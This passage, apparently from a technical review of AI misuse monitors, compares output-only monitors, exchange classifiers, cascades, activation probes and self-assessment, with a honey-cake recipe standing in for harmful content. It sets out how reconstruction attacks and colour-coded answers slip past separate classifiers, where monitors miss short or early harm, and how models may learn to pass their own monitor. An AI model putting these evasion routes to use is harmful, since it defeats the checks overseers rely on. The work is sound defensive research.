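| Blend with ω = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The classifier's score rises after "secret", which could introduce a recipe, and falls at "patience". The answer is harmless, so y = 0. The penalties add up to about 2.4 if training uses the current score and 3.7 if it uses the highest score so far. The second total is larger because the false alarm is penalized again at every later token. This matches the damage a false alarm does in use, where no later token can undo it.

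With a threshold of 0.65, the system stops the answer at "secret", before the customer can read the part about patience. With a threshold of 0.8, she gets the whole answer, but so might someone whose answer continues with 400 grams of honey and scores only 0.75.

A classifier's score is useless if the system does not act on it. In Anthropic's bug bounty, the flaw that delivered up to 128 tokens after a flag was in the software around the classifier. The classifier itself had worked correctly, so a test that scores complete answers offline would have shown a good detection rate and missed the flaw. In the sample of Claude.ai exchanges, 128 tokens is about a fifth of the average answer, and it is enough for a cake recipe. Sharma and colleagues conclude that red-teamers need to attack the deployed system as well as the classifier.

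### Finding where the harm begins

Many answers start harmlessly. If a harmful passage follows three innocent paragraphs, the training method of Sharma and colleagues pushes the classifier to score those paragraphs as harmful too. This teaches the classifier to anticipate harm, but some answers with the same opening will turn out to be fine. *Kelp* (2025) points out that training only on the last token encourages a monitor to react late and leaves its earlier scores unstable. Its training method pushes the first few scores towards harmless and the last few towards the label of the whole answer.

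Zhao and colleagues instead try to locate the first harmful token. They cut an unsafe answer at each token and have several language models continue it from there. If at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe, the token becomes a candidate. Another model then checks whether the text up to that point is already unsafe, since models sometimes write harmful continuations of harmless text. They treat the first token that passes both checks as the start of the harm.

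The resulting monitor stops an answer after two suspicious tokens in a row, so one odd word doesn't end a conversation. On English answers, it scored two to three F₁ points below the version that reads complete answers. This seems a small loss in exchange for getting a verdict during generation.

The monitor's timing is less certain. Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the monitor's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which introduces a competing monitor, used 300 answers in which people had marked the individual unsafe tokens. It found that the largest version of Zhao and colleagues' monitor, and another monitor, SCM-7B, tended to stop answers before anything unsafe had appeared. Both findings could be true, because a flag can fall in the right sentence but before the harmful words. *NExT-Guard* suggests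 that the monitors may react to keywords, which could lead them to stop harmless answers that contain words such as "bomb".

Lenin and colleagues report that their monitor has the highest average F₁ of the streaming monitors they compare, scoring 83.6 across six English test sets against 81.0 for the best streaming model from Zhao and colleagues. This margin may overstate their monitor's advantage. Lenin and colleagues chose their thresholds on those six test sets, although a check on held-out halves lowered the score only to 83.3. More importantly, they built some of their training data around mistakes an earlier version had made on the same tests. They removed copies of the test answers, but the training still targeted the kinds of mistake that these tests measure.

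Even if the score is accurate, the monitor missed 19.5% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the safe ones. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks once per sentence instead of once per token, reports an average false-positive rate of 7.41%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 74,000 of a million ordinary exchanges, while Anthropic's system flagged about 500 per million on live traffic. The real gap is probably smaller, because the test sets contain many more borderline answers than live traffic does. A developer would probably still have to raise the thresholds before letting these monitors interrupt anyone.

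### Text that has already gone out

A streaming monitor usually can't recognise harm until the model has written some harmful text. This helps explain why roughly 1% of jailbreak attempts still produced something harmful when Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier.

Developers can adjust how quickly a monitor reacts. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that stops an answer after it flags k tokens as harmful. Setting k to 1 gives the fastest reaction, but a single wrongly flagged token ends the answer. With a larger k, the monitor can make some mistakes without stopping the answer, but more harmful text gets through.

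A better solution is to delay the display slightly. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text for the most severe harms. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this with a 40-token buffer. When the monitor flags something, the system backs up and has the model try again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The average extra wait was about 70 tokens, which a user would hardly notice with a fast model.

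How much a short leak matters depends on the kind of harm. A one-word insult can hurt someone, but a single line about preheating the oven gives a rival baker little help.

The extra computation is a smaller worry. Lenin and colleagues' monitor has 0.8 billion parameters and takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when it checks 64 answers at once on one high-end graphics processor. It can score one token while the guarded model writes the next.

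### Answers that mean little on their own

The strongest objection to judging only the answer is that many answers are ambiguous without the request. "Yes, that's right" could confirm the bakery's opening hours or the recipe. "400 grams" could be the amount of honey in the cake or the weight of a loaf. In these cases, the attacker's own message contains part of the information she needs, so the premise that a useful answer must contain all of it is false.

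Most recent streaming monitors deal with this by reading the request too. *FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming monitor as a function of the user's request, the answer so far and the newest token. Zhao and colleagues' monitor and Lenin and colleagues' monitor also receive the request. These monitors are therefore exchange classifiers, and their results are only indirect evidence for judging the answer alone. Sharma and colleagues' classifier, the second-model check and the guessing step in backtranslation all work without the request.

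However, a monitor that reads the request can end up judging the request instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues found this by testing a monitor on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The first version of their monitor flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It was mostly judging the request, since a monitor that misjudged the answers would occasionally flag only the safe one, and this one never did. Among the harmful answers it flagged, the typical flag came 40 tokens before the harm began.

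This is because nearly 98% of the unsafe answers in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the monitor could do well without reading very far. Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the monitor on about 106,000 new answers, built in safe and unsafe pairs, and averaged its weights with those of the original. This cut false positives by 38% but did not fully fix the problem. In an earlier round of the same work, the retrained copy caught 72.6% of the answers that turned harmful midway, but the averaged model caught only 47.6%.

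An output-side monitor cannot use this shortcut because it never receives the request. This is an advantage of judging the answer alone, but it has to be weighed against the short answers the monitor cannot interpret.

### Training the model to write safer answers

A developer can also use judgements about answers to train the guarded model. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the best-known version. Older safety training taught a model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer it can within a safety policy. For example, if a user asks about a chemical hazard, the model might explain how to store the substance safely but not how to misuse it.

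This kind of training also assumes that safety depends on what the model writes, but it isn't detection because it only changes what the model tends to write. A monitor checks a specific answer and can stop it.

Zhao and colleagues used their monitor to train a small Qwen model, rewarding the model whenever the monitor classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe. The share of answers that a larger, independent model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate also rose, from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many of these refusals were reasonable because most of the test prompts were harmful, but the model had mainly learned to be safe by refusing.

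They then added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and 86.5% of the answers were safe. The model could evidently respond to many harmful prompts without refusing or giving dangerous help. A different judge rated 98.1% of the same model's answers safe, so the safety figure depends a lot on the judge.

If a developer uses the same monitor to train a model and to check its answers afterwards, any kind of harmful answer the monitor misses will be neither discouraged in training nor stopped later. Zhao and colleagues did not use their own monitor to grade the trained model, because the model might have learned to pass the monitor's checks without becoming safer. A developer who trains a model this way has the same reason to check its answers with a different monitor.

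## The case for judging request and answer together

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. Further testing had revealed two kinds of attack that could get past both of the earlier classifiers, because neither read enough of the conversation to recognise them.

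### What falls between two monitors

In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through harmless text and has the model put it back together. The rival baker might paste in a long history of the village with the words of her question spread through it, then ask the assistant to collect them and answer. The input-side monitor receives mostly local history. The question appears in one piece only after the assistant starts writing, when the input-side monitor has already run.

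The output-side monitor could still catch the recipe, so the rival may also need an obfuscated answer. She might ask for a paint-mixing guide in which each colour stands for an ingredient, with white for flour and gold for honey. The assistant tells her to mix 400 grams of white with 250 grams of gold. Anyone who has read her message can follow the recipe, but the output-side monitor receives only slightly odd advice about paint.

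Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised answers, such as those in a standard computer encoding, make sense without the request, so a monitor that reads only the answer can learn to flag them. Disguises also tend to make the model's answers worse, though some reduce quality much less than others.

The input classifier was supposed to cover the remaining gap, because Sharma and colleagues had trained it to block requests that set up a code. But attackers can combine the two attacks, and the input classifier may then miss the set-up as well.

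Making both monitors stricter would not solve this. An honest customer repainting her kitchen could get the same advice about white and gold, so an output-side monitor that blocked the rival's answer would also block hers. An input-side monitor that blocked the colour code would also block a parent who set up the same code for a treasure hunt. Only this code and this answer together reveal the recipe, so a monitor needs to see both to recognise it.

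### How an exchange classifier works

An exchange classifier first judges only the request, as an input classifier would. If the request passes, the guarded model begins to answer, and the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation so far. If a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer.

Judging the request and answer together gives the classifier another chance to catch the scattered question. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often become detectable once the model starts responding, because it tends to reassemble the fragments in ways that resemble ciphers their input classifiers already blocked. The paint guide also becomes easier to recognise, because the classifier has the rival's list of colours when it reads the quantities.

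The open monitor that Lenin and colleagues built does the same thing token by token, and they give the details that Anthropic leaves out. After each token t, the monitor estimates

pₜ = P(unsafe | request, answer up to token t)

and the system stops the answer at the first token where

pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ and pₜ ≥ 0.70.

The second condition catches answers that gradually become harmful, while ignoring a single moderately suspicious token. The first condition is for very short answers. If the rival asks whether the cake has 400 grams of honey and the assistant writes "Yes", there is no second token to confirm the suspicion. Lenin and colleagues point out that a rule that needs a long run of high scores can do well on public tests, where harmful answers are usually long, and still be unable to catch a one-word answer.

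Prompt caching lets the classifier judge each batch in the context of the whole conversation without rereading it every time. The system stores the results of the computation for text the classifier has already read, so each batch adds little more than the computation for its own tokens. With the average lengths from Claude.ai (about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output) and batches of, say, 20 tokens, the classifier processes about 19,900 tokens per exchange. Without caching, it would have to process about 590,000.

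Anthropic's exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues ran their standard input classifier on the answer as well as the request. This is less surprising given that the 2025 chemical-weapons version of the input classifier already had fixed instructions to check whether any turn by the user or the assistant was harmful, including a partial answer.

However, the exchange classifier made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run than the separate input and output classifiers. The old output classifier was a small internal model, whereas the exchange classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and has to read the answers as well as the requests.

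### Does seeing both help?

The idea is older than Anthropic's system. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop a model from helping people make a bomb. Their "transcript classifier", another term for an exchange classifier, was GPT-4o prompted to work through a checklist. The system blocked the exchange if the answer to any item was "yes" or if the classifier's reply did not have the expected structure.

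The study scored each classifier by the share of harmless requests it would have to refuse in order to catch every successful jailbreak, and considered a classifier broken if it scored above 5%. The study's own classifier scored 0.12% against four kinds of attack, the best overall result. But in a collection of 321 existing jailbreaks, one consistently got past it. Because the classifier had no adjustable threshold, it could catch that jailbreak only by refusing every request, so it scored 100% on that collection.

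Access to the request did not reliably help the other classifiers. When the rewriting attack PAIR targeted the classifiers, two versions of Llama Guard 2, which read both the request and the answer, scored 5.8% and 6.5%, while three classifiers that read only the answer scored 0.35% or less. This shows that a good classifier that reads only the answer can beat a mediocre one that reads both. It doesn't show that reading the request is harmful, because these classifiers differ in many other ways.

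Reading the request also exposes a classifier to text that the attacker wrote. Wang, Hughes and colleagues enclosed the conversation in random tags and put it in capitals so that the classifier would not mistake it for instructions. Monitors that read only the answer have a similar problem, because an attacker can ask the guarded model to write the misleading text. An attack of this kind broke all five existing classifiers in the study, including the three that never received the request.

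In October 2026, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues published a better-controlled comparison, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had a language model judge whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. About half of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 answers were judged to comply. Whether a prompt led to a harmful answer also depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that did so with at least one model, 18 did so with all seven.

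They then trained five classifiers on requests with answers and tested them with and without the answer. On a measure that combines precision and detection rate over all thresholds, four of the classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 from the request alone, and between 0.65 and 0.71 with the answer. The fifth, a version of Llama Guard 3, went from 0.05 to 0.89. Most of this gain came from the first 30% of the answer, which was enough for the classifiers to reach roughly 85% to 95% of their full score. This is encouraging for monitors that have to decide while the model is still writing.

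The gain is probably exaggerated, because a classifier trained on requests with answers may perform poorly when the answer is missing. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that one trained only on requests might do better. Their results are still good evidence that a monitor of requests should also read the answer. The larger problem is that they never tested the answer alone, so it is unclear how much adding the request would help a monitor of answers, which is the comparison that matters for the paint guide.

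An exchange classifier may also end up judging only the request, as the first version of Lenin and colleagues' monitor did. Cunningham and colleagues report no test for this, and their exchange classifier started out as a request classifier. A monitor that ignores the answer could do well against attackers while blocking safe answers to alarming questions.

### Screening everything, judging a tenth

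To reduce the computation needed, Cunningham and colleagues arranged a small and a large exchange classifier as a cascade, in which only the large one can refuse. The small one can raise many false alarms because each leads only to a second reading, which the user never notices. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a plain-language account of the system, compares this to referring a customer to a manager instead of turning them away.

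If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, then the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂.

In Anthropic's cascade, the first model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the second model's compute, c₂, is 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Reducing the compute used by the larger second model would therefore save very little. The next saving had to come from the first stage, where the production system that followed uses a probe that needs almost no compute.

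The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced compute threefold by itself, and screening reduced it by roughly another factor of two.

In a cascade, the larger classifier can catch only the attacks that the smaller one passes on. If the first stage passes on 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag "the vast majority" of attacks in their internal red-teaming data, but the smaller classifier could still miss an attack unlike any in that data.

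A first stage that judged only the request would take even less computation, but it could miss harmful answers. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) tested this arrangement by reviewing an answer only if its prompt had some level of risk. This caught 77.3% of the harmful answers and missed 32, all of them answers to prompts rated as harmless. Anthropic's first stage checks both the request and the answer, so it can send an exchange to the next stage even when only the answer is harmful. OpenAI's first stage, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, is a fast classifier that checks whether the content is about biology. This is simpler than spotting a jailbreak, but it sends many harmless exchanges, such as homework questions, to the next stage.

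### Four systems under attack

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack four systems in turn, starting with the researchers' own implementation of the separate classifiers, followed by the exchange classifier, the cascade and the production system. Participants got access to the guarded model and eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had to find one strategy that worked on all eight. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign.

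Language models graded the answers. For each question, they first wrote a marking scheme based on the answers of a model without safeguards. For the honey cake, a scheme might give a point each for details such as the flour, the honey and the oven temperature. If the unguarded model typically earns ten points, a jailbroken answer needs at least five to count as a success. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

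The grading is imperfect. In the earlier bug bounty, Sharma and colleagues found that some participants had scored points by getting the model to write very long answers, which contained plenty of technical detail but gave little help. Some of the vulnerabilities in the later campaigns may be of this kind too.

The costs in the table are relative to the separate classifiers, and the last column gives the share of live traffic that each system flagged for refusal.

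| System | Guarded model | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative cost | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

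The fall in cost is large and hard to dispute. The refusal figures also look solid, because they come from so much live traffic that chance should matter little. With both systems set to the same refusal rate on WildChat, the exchange classifier refused about half as much live traffic as the separate classifiers, or about 350 fewer queries per million. However, the two systems protected different models and may have received slightly different mixes of questions.

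Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt than the separate classifiers, but this figure is uncertain because there were only two vulnerabilities to count. Their published rates give 2.1 instead, a difference that is small compared with that uncertainty.

### Could the difference be luck?

Suppose the two systems were equally secure, so that attackers found vulnerabilities at the same rate per query in each. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. It should then have had about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

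Σ C(15, k) · 0.245ᵏ · 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 2

which comes to 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.249. In other words, two equally secure systems would produce a gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

On these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the separate classifiers' true vulnerability rate runs from half to 19 times the exchange classifier's. The interval assumes that the discoveries were independent. If one red-teamer found several of the 13 by varying a single trick, the evidence is even weaker.

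The difference is even smaller for the most dangerous attacks. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at half detail or better, compared with one on the exchange classifier, but the ratio per query is only 1.3. The attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 for the other four. However, these hours are self-reported, and one discovery is weak evidence of how long the next would take.

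Pooling the three systems that judge request and answer together gives a stronger result. They had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and if their true rate were the same as the separate classifiers', they would do this well only about 4.5% of the time. This is probably the paper's best statistical evidence for judging the two together, but the three systems differ from the separate classifiers in much more than their access to the request.

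The production system has the lowest rate, but one more vulnerability would have raised it to 10.1 per million, which is worse than the cascade's. It is also the only system for which the paper reports that no attacker got answers to all eight questions, even at half detail. But if such universal jailbreaks were as easy to find as they were against the separate classifiers, attackers would still find none in 198,000 queries about 32% of the time.

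### What else changed between the systems

The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, so some of the difference could come from the guarded models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this should not matter much, because the earlier work showed that the classifiers largely determine how robust a system is. They are referring to the bug-bounty tests, in which safety training barely lowered the attack success rate and the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction.

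This reply is reasonable but not conclusive. Those tests compared versions of one model with and without safety training, not an older model with a newer, more capable one. A newer model might refuse more attacks, or it might be better at following a complicated disguise and still giving a detailed answer, so it is hard to say even which system the change of model favoured.

A more serious problem is that the classifiers differed in size. A small model read the answers in the old system, while Claude Haiku 3.5 read them in the new one. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust, so the exchange classifier might have done better because it was a more capable model rather than because it also read the request. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to test a Haiku-sized classifier that reads only the answer.

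The rules of the bounty also changed before the cascade was tested. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and marking schemes to practise on, and paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. They found that the practice material improved the submissions, which should have made the later systems look worse. But participants also no longer had to spend credits on queries. If this led them to send more queries for each discovery, the number of discoveries per million queries would fall without the system becoming safer.

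The separate classifiers still have the two gaps, and an exchange classifier has information that can close them. That argument and the lower refusal rate at the same threshold setting support the exchange classifier more strongly than the comparison of 13 vulnerabilities with 2.

Relying on an exchange classifier alone also gives up a layer of defence. An output-side monitor that never receives the request can still catch a plainly written recipe when a clever request has misled the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could run both, but they tested only the exchange classifier for simplicity.

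A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. In an earlier abstract, Cunningham and colleagues presented the cascade as their production system and wrote that over 560,000 red-teaming queries demonstrated protection against universal jailbreaks, since no attack had gotten answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's. But according to a footnote in the January 2026 version of their paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade. This took substantial effort and automated tools, so a novice would be unlikely to repeat it, but a novice could use a universal jailbreak that an expert passed on.

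## The case for using the guarded model's own signals

An exchange classifier has to reprocess a conversation that the guarded model has just processed. To write the paint-mixing guide, the bakery's assistant had to keep track of which colour stood for honey and which for flour. If the model's internal calculations contain that information, a monitor could use it instead of decoding the disguise itself.

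Developers can use a probe to read the guarded model's internal calculations while it writes, or ask the model to judge its own answer when it has finished (self-assessment). Both methods take little extra compute because the guarded model has already done most of the work. It is harder to show that they also draw on better information than a separate monitor does.

### How a probe works

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

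p = σ(wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 50%, a total of 3 becomes about 95% and a total of −3 becomes about 5%. Training adjusts only w and b, so the guarded model does not change.

Cunningham and colleagues built a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and combined the activations from all its layers into a single input, because using fewer layers let more attacks through. The probe gives a new score at every token, so it can stop an answer midway. The activations at each token depend on all the earlier text, including the request, so the probe is an exchange classifier too.

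A single odd token can set off a simple probe, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the totals of the last 16 tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose the assistant describes a honey cake as "to die for". The word "die" might score 8, which on its own would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. If the fifteen tokens before it score −4 each, the average over all sixteen tokens is −3.25, which gives about 4%. A passage that actually lists a harmful recipe would raise the scores of many tokens in a row, and so raise the average.

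A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer ones did worse. In use, the system replaces the window average with a running score that it updates with each new token's score, so older scores gradually count for less. This requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

The averaging may make very short harmful answers harder to catch. If the rival baker asks whether the cake has 400 grams of honey, the harmful answer is the single token "Yes", and the preceding harmless tokens could dilute its score just as they diluted the false alarm.

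### Sparing the harmless opening

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, which causes the same problem that streaming monitors of answers have. Suppose two answers open with the same history of the bakery, and then one gives away the recipe while the other doesn't. Ordinary training pushes the probe to predict a 50% chance of harm throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

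Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position a weight that depends on the probe's own score there. The training process minimises

Σ aₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

and the second sum runs over all scored positions s. The penalty ℓ is −log p for a harmful exchange (y = 1) and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one (y = 0), where p is the probability at that position. The setting τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. As it approaches zero, only the highest score counts, and as it grows, all positions count equally. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

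Here is how this works for an answer that leaks the recipe, treating each part of the answer as one position:

| | History of the bakery | Praise for the cake | Ingredients | Quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged score | −3 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Penalty | 3.05 | 3.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Weight | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11.9% | 87.7% |

With equal weights, the two harmless parts would account for 94% of the penalty, so training would mostly push up their scores. With these weights they account for only 14%, and the overall penalty is small because the probe gives the recipe a high score. The probe can therefore keep giving the history of the bakery a low score. Low scores on every part would still be penalised. If all four parts scored −3, the weights would be equal and the average penalty would be 3.05.

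By contrast, a single false alarm raises the penalty sharply. If a harmless answer had one part that scored 3 and three that scored −3, the part that scored 3 would get over 99% of the weight, and the penalty would be about 3.0, compared with 0.8 under equal weights. This suits a streaming monitor, where one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most. The combination also outperformed the older method of Sharma and colleagues, which gradually shifts training towards the highest score so far. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an earlier probe by McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used softmax weights similarly, but to judge a complete sequence once rather than score it as it appeared.

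### What the probe costs and catches

To illustrate the cost, Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each in the version with 27 billion parameters. A probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so it takes

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

operations per token. An external classifier the size of the smallest model in their example, with four billion parameters, takes about 8 billion. That is roughly 21,000 times as many. Next to the 54 billion or so operations that the 27-billion-parameter model itself needs for each token, the probe's cost is practically nothing.

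External classifiers were expensive enough that developers had to choose between a capable one and one they could run on everything. Probes largely remove that tradeoff, but only for whoever runs the guarded model, because a company that uses a model through someone else's service usually can't see its activations. A probe is also specific to one model, so a developer who releases a new model has to train a new probe.

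Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. It did better than the smaller of two external classifiers and nearly as well as the larger, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5.

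This is an impressive result for a method that uses so little compute, but there are reasons to expect worse in practice. The attacks were recordings, so nobody was trying to get past this probe. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if useful text had already appeared. The tests were limited to 20,000 tokens of context, barely more than the average exchange on Claude.ai. An attacker can hide a request in something much longer.

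The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Setting all the classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat does not prevent this, because few WildChat users ask advanced chemistry questions. Scientists were already the users most likely to be refused by mistake, and using a probe alone would probably make that worse.

### Why two different monitors help each other

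Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of their raw scores:

z = α · z₁ + (1 − α) · z₂

Suppose the paint guide gets a score of 3 from the probe and −1 from the classifier. With equal weights, the combined score is 1, or a probability of about 73%, so the probe can make up for the classifier's mistake. Averaging wouldn't help if both had made the same mistake, so it matters how much their errors overlap. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same ones.

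On the red-teaming data, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked attacks less similarly than the two external classifiers did. Adding the second external classifier therefore helped only modestly, although it took far more compute than the probe. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best α for each pair on the same data they used for testing, which makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the gain from combining them doesn't depend on that choice.

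The experiment doesn't show whether the probe helped because it read the activations of the model that wrote the answer. The probe was attached to Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either external classifier, so it may have helped simply because a more capable model had processed the text. It may even have been reading answers that other models had written, since none of the systems that red-teamers attacked in the paper guarded Claude Sonnet 4. A fair test would compare a probe on the guarded model with a probe on an equally capable model that only reads the conversation. The difference matters to the argument that the model that wrote an answer is best placed to judge it. It hardly matters to a developer, because the guarded model already computes its activations as it answers, while another large model would have to be run separately.

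### The production system

Anthropic's production system puts the probe first. It scores every exchange as the guarded model writes, and if the score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

In the earlier cascade, only the second model could decide to refuse, whereas here the probe's score gets slightly more than half the weight. If the probe gives a chemist's harmless question a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is 0.85, which is still on the suspicious side. The classifier therefore can't always correct the probe when it confidently mistakes a harmless user for a suspicious one.

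The classifier also evaluates the evidence differently from the probe, but the system can use that difference only to overrule some of the probe's false alarms. As in any cascade, the classifier can't catch what the first stage lets through.

In the shadow deployment of December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The earlier version, described by Sharma and colleagues, refused 0.38% of live traffic.

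The compute saving follows almost directly from the escalation rate. If running the Haiku classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running it on 5.5% takes 0.055 units, and the probe adds almost nothing. The previous cascade used about 0.43 units, so the new system should need about an eighth as much compute, which is what Cunningham and colleagues report. In their offline tests, a similar arrangement beat the Haiku classifier with a hundredth of its compute. The production system uses about an eighteenth, so Anthropic gave up part of the possible saving to send more exchanges to the second stage.

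A month of shadow deployment gives good evidence about running costs and false alarms, but not about missed attacks, because nobody knows how many of the unflagged exchanges were harmful. The paper's evidence on missed attacks comes from its red-teaming campaign, in which attackers found one serious vulnerability.

### Reading the request from the inside

Internal signals can also support a judgement about the request alone. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for differences in how eight small open models process jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. They stacked the activations from N prompts into a block of numbers with three dimensions (prompts, tokens and activations), then approximated the block by a sum of simple patterns:

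X ≈ Σ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ

For each pattern r, the list aᵣ contains one number per prompt, measuring how strongly the pattern appears in that prompt. The other two lists describe where in the text and in which activations the pattern appears. The symbol ∘ means multiplying every combination of entries, one from each list. A small classifier uses each prompt's numbers to classify it as a jailbreak or not.

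The two kinds of prompt formed clearly separate clusters. Kadali and Papalexakis also trained a separate classifier for each layer to find where the difference was greatest, and then had the model skip the most affected layers while answering. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed, so that any improvement had to come from skipping layers. Skipping layers blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

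Those figures measure the effect of skipping layers, not detection rates. Disturbing 6% of harmless prompts would also be hard to accept in a product, since that means 60,000 in every million. The clusters are interesting, but a classifier trained to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts learns how jailbreaks appear in the model's internal activity, not whether the model disclosed anything. Like any other input-side monitor, it can therefore miss accidental leaks.

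### Asking the model afterwards

Self-assessment uses no activations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then returns

- a verdict on whether the user may have been asking for something harmful
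- the category of harm
- a number that tells human reviewers how urgent the case is
- a note of any refusal
- its reason for the verdict, in one sentence.

If the rival baker had obtained the paint guide, a good assessment would report that the user had made a disguised request for a secret recipe and that the assistant had not refused. Reviewers could search for such cases without reading every conversation about paint. The fourth item, whether the assistant refused, is useful because an alarming request that Claude refused needs a different response from one that it answered. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, adds that users don't see the assessment exchange and that it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

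Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the guarded model's stored results for the conversation (its KV cache) are still available when the answer ends. The model has to process only the new instruction and write a few tokens. A separate monitor would have to process the whole conversation, which is nearly 20,000 tokens for an average exchange on Claude.ai. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation on live traffic.

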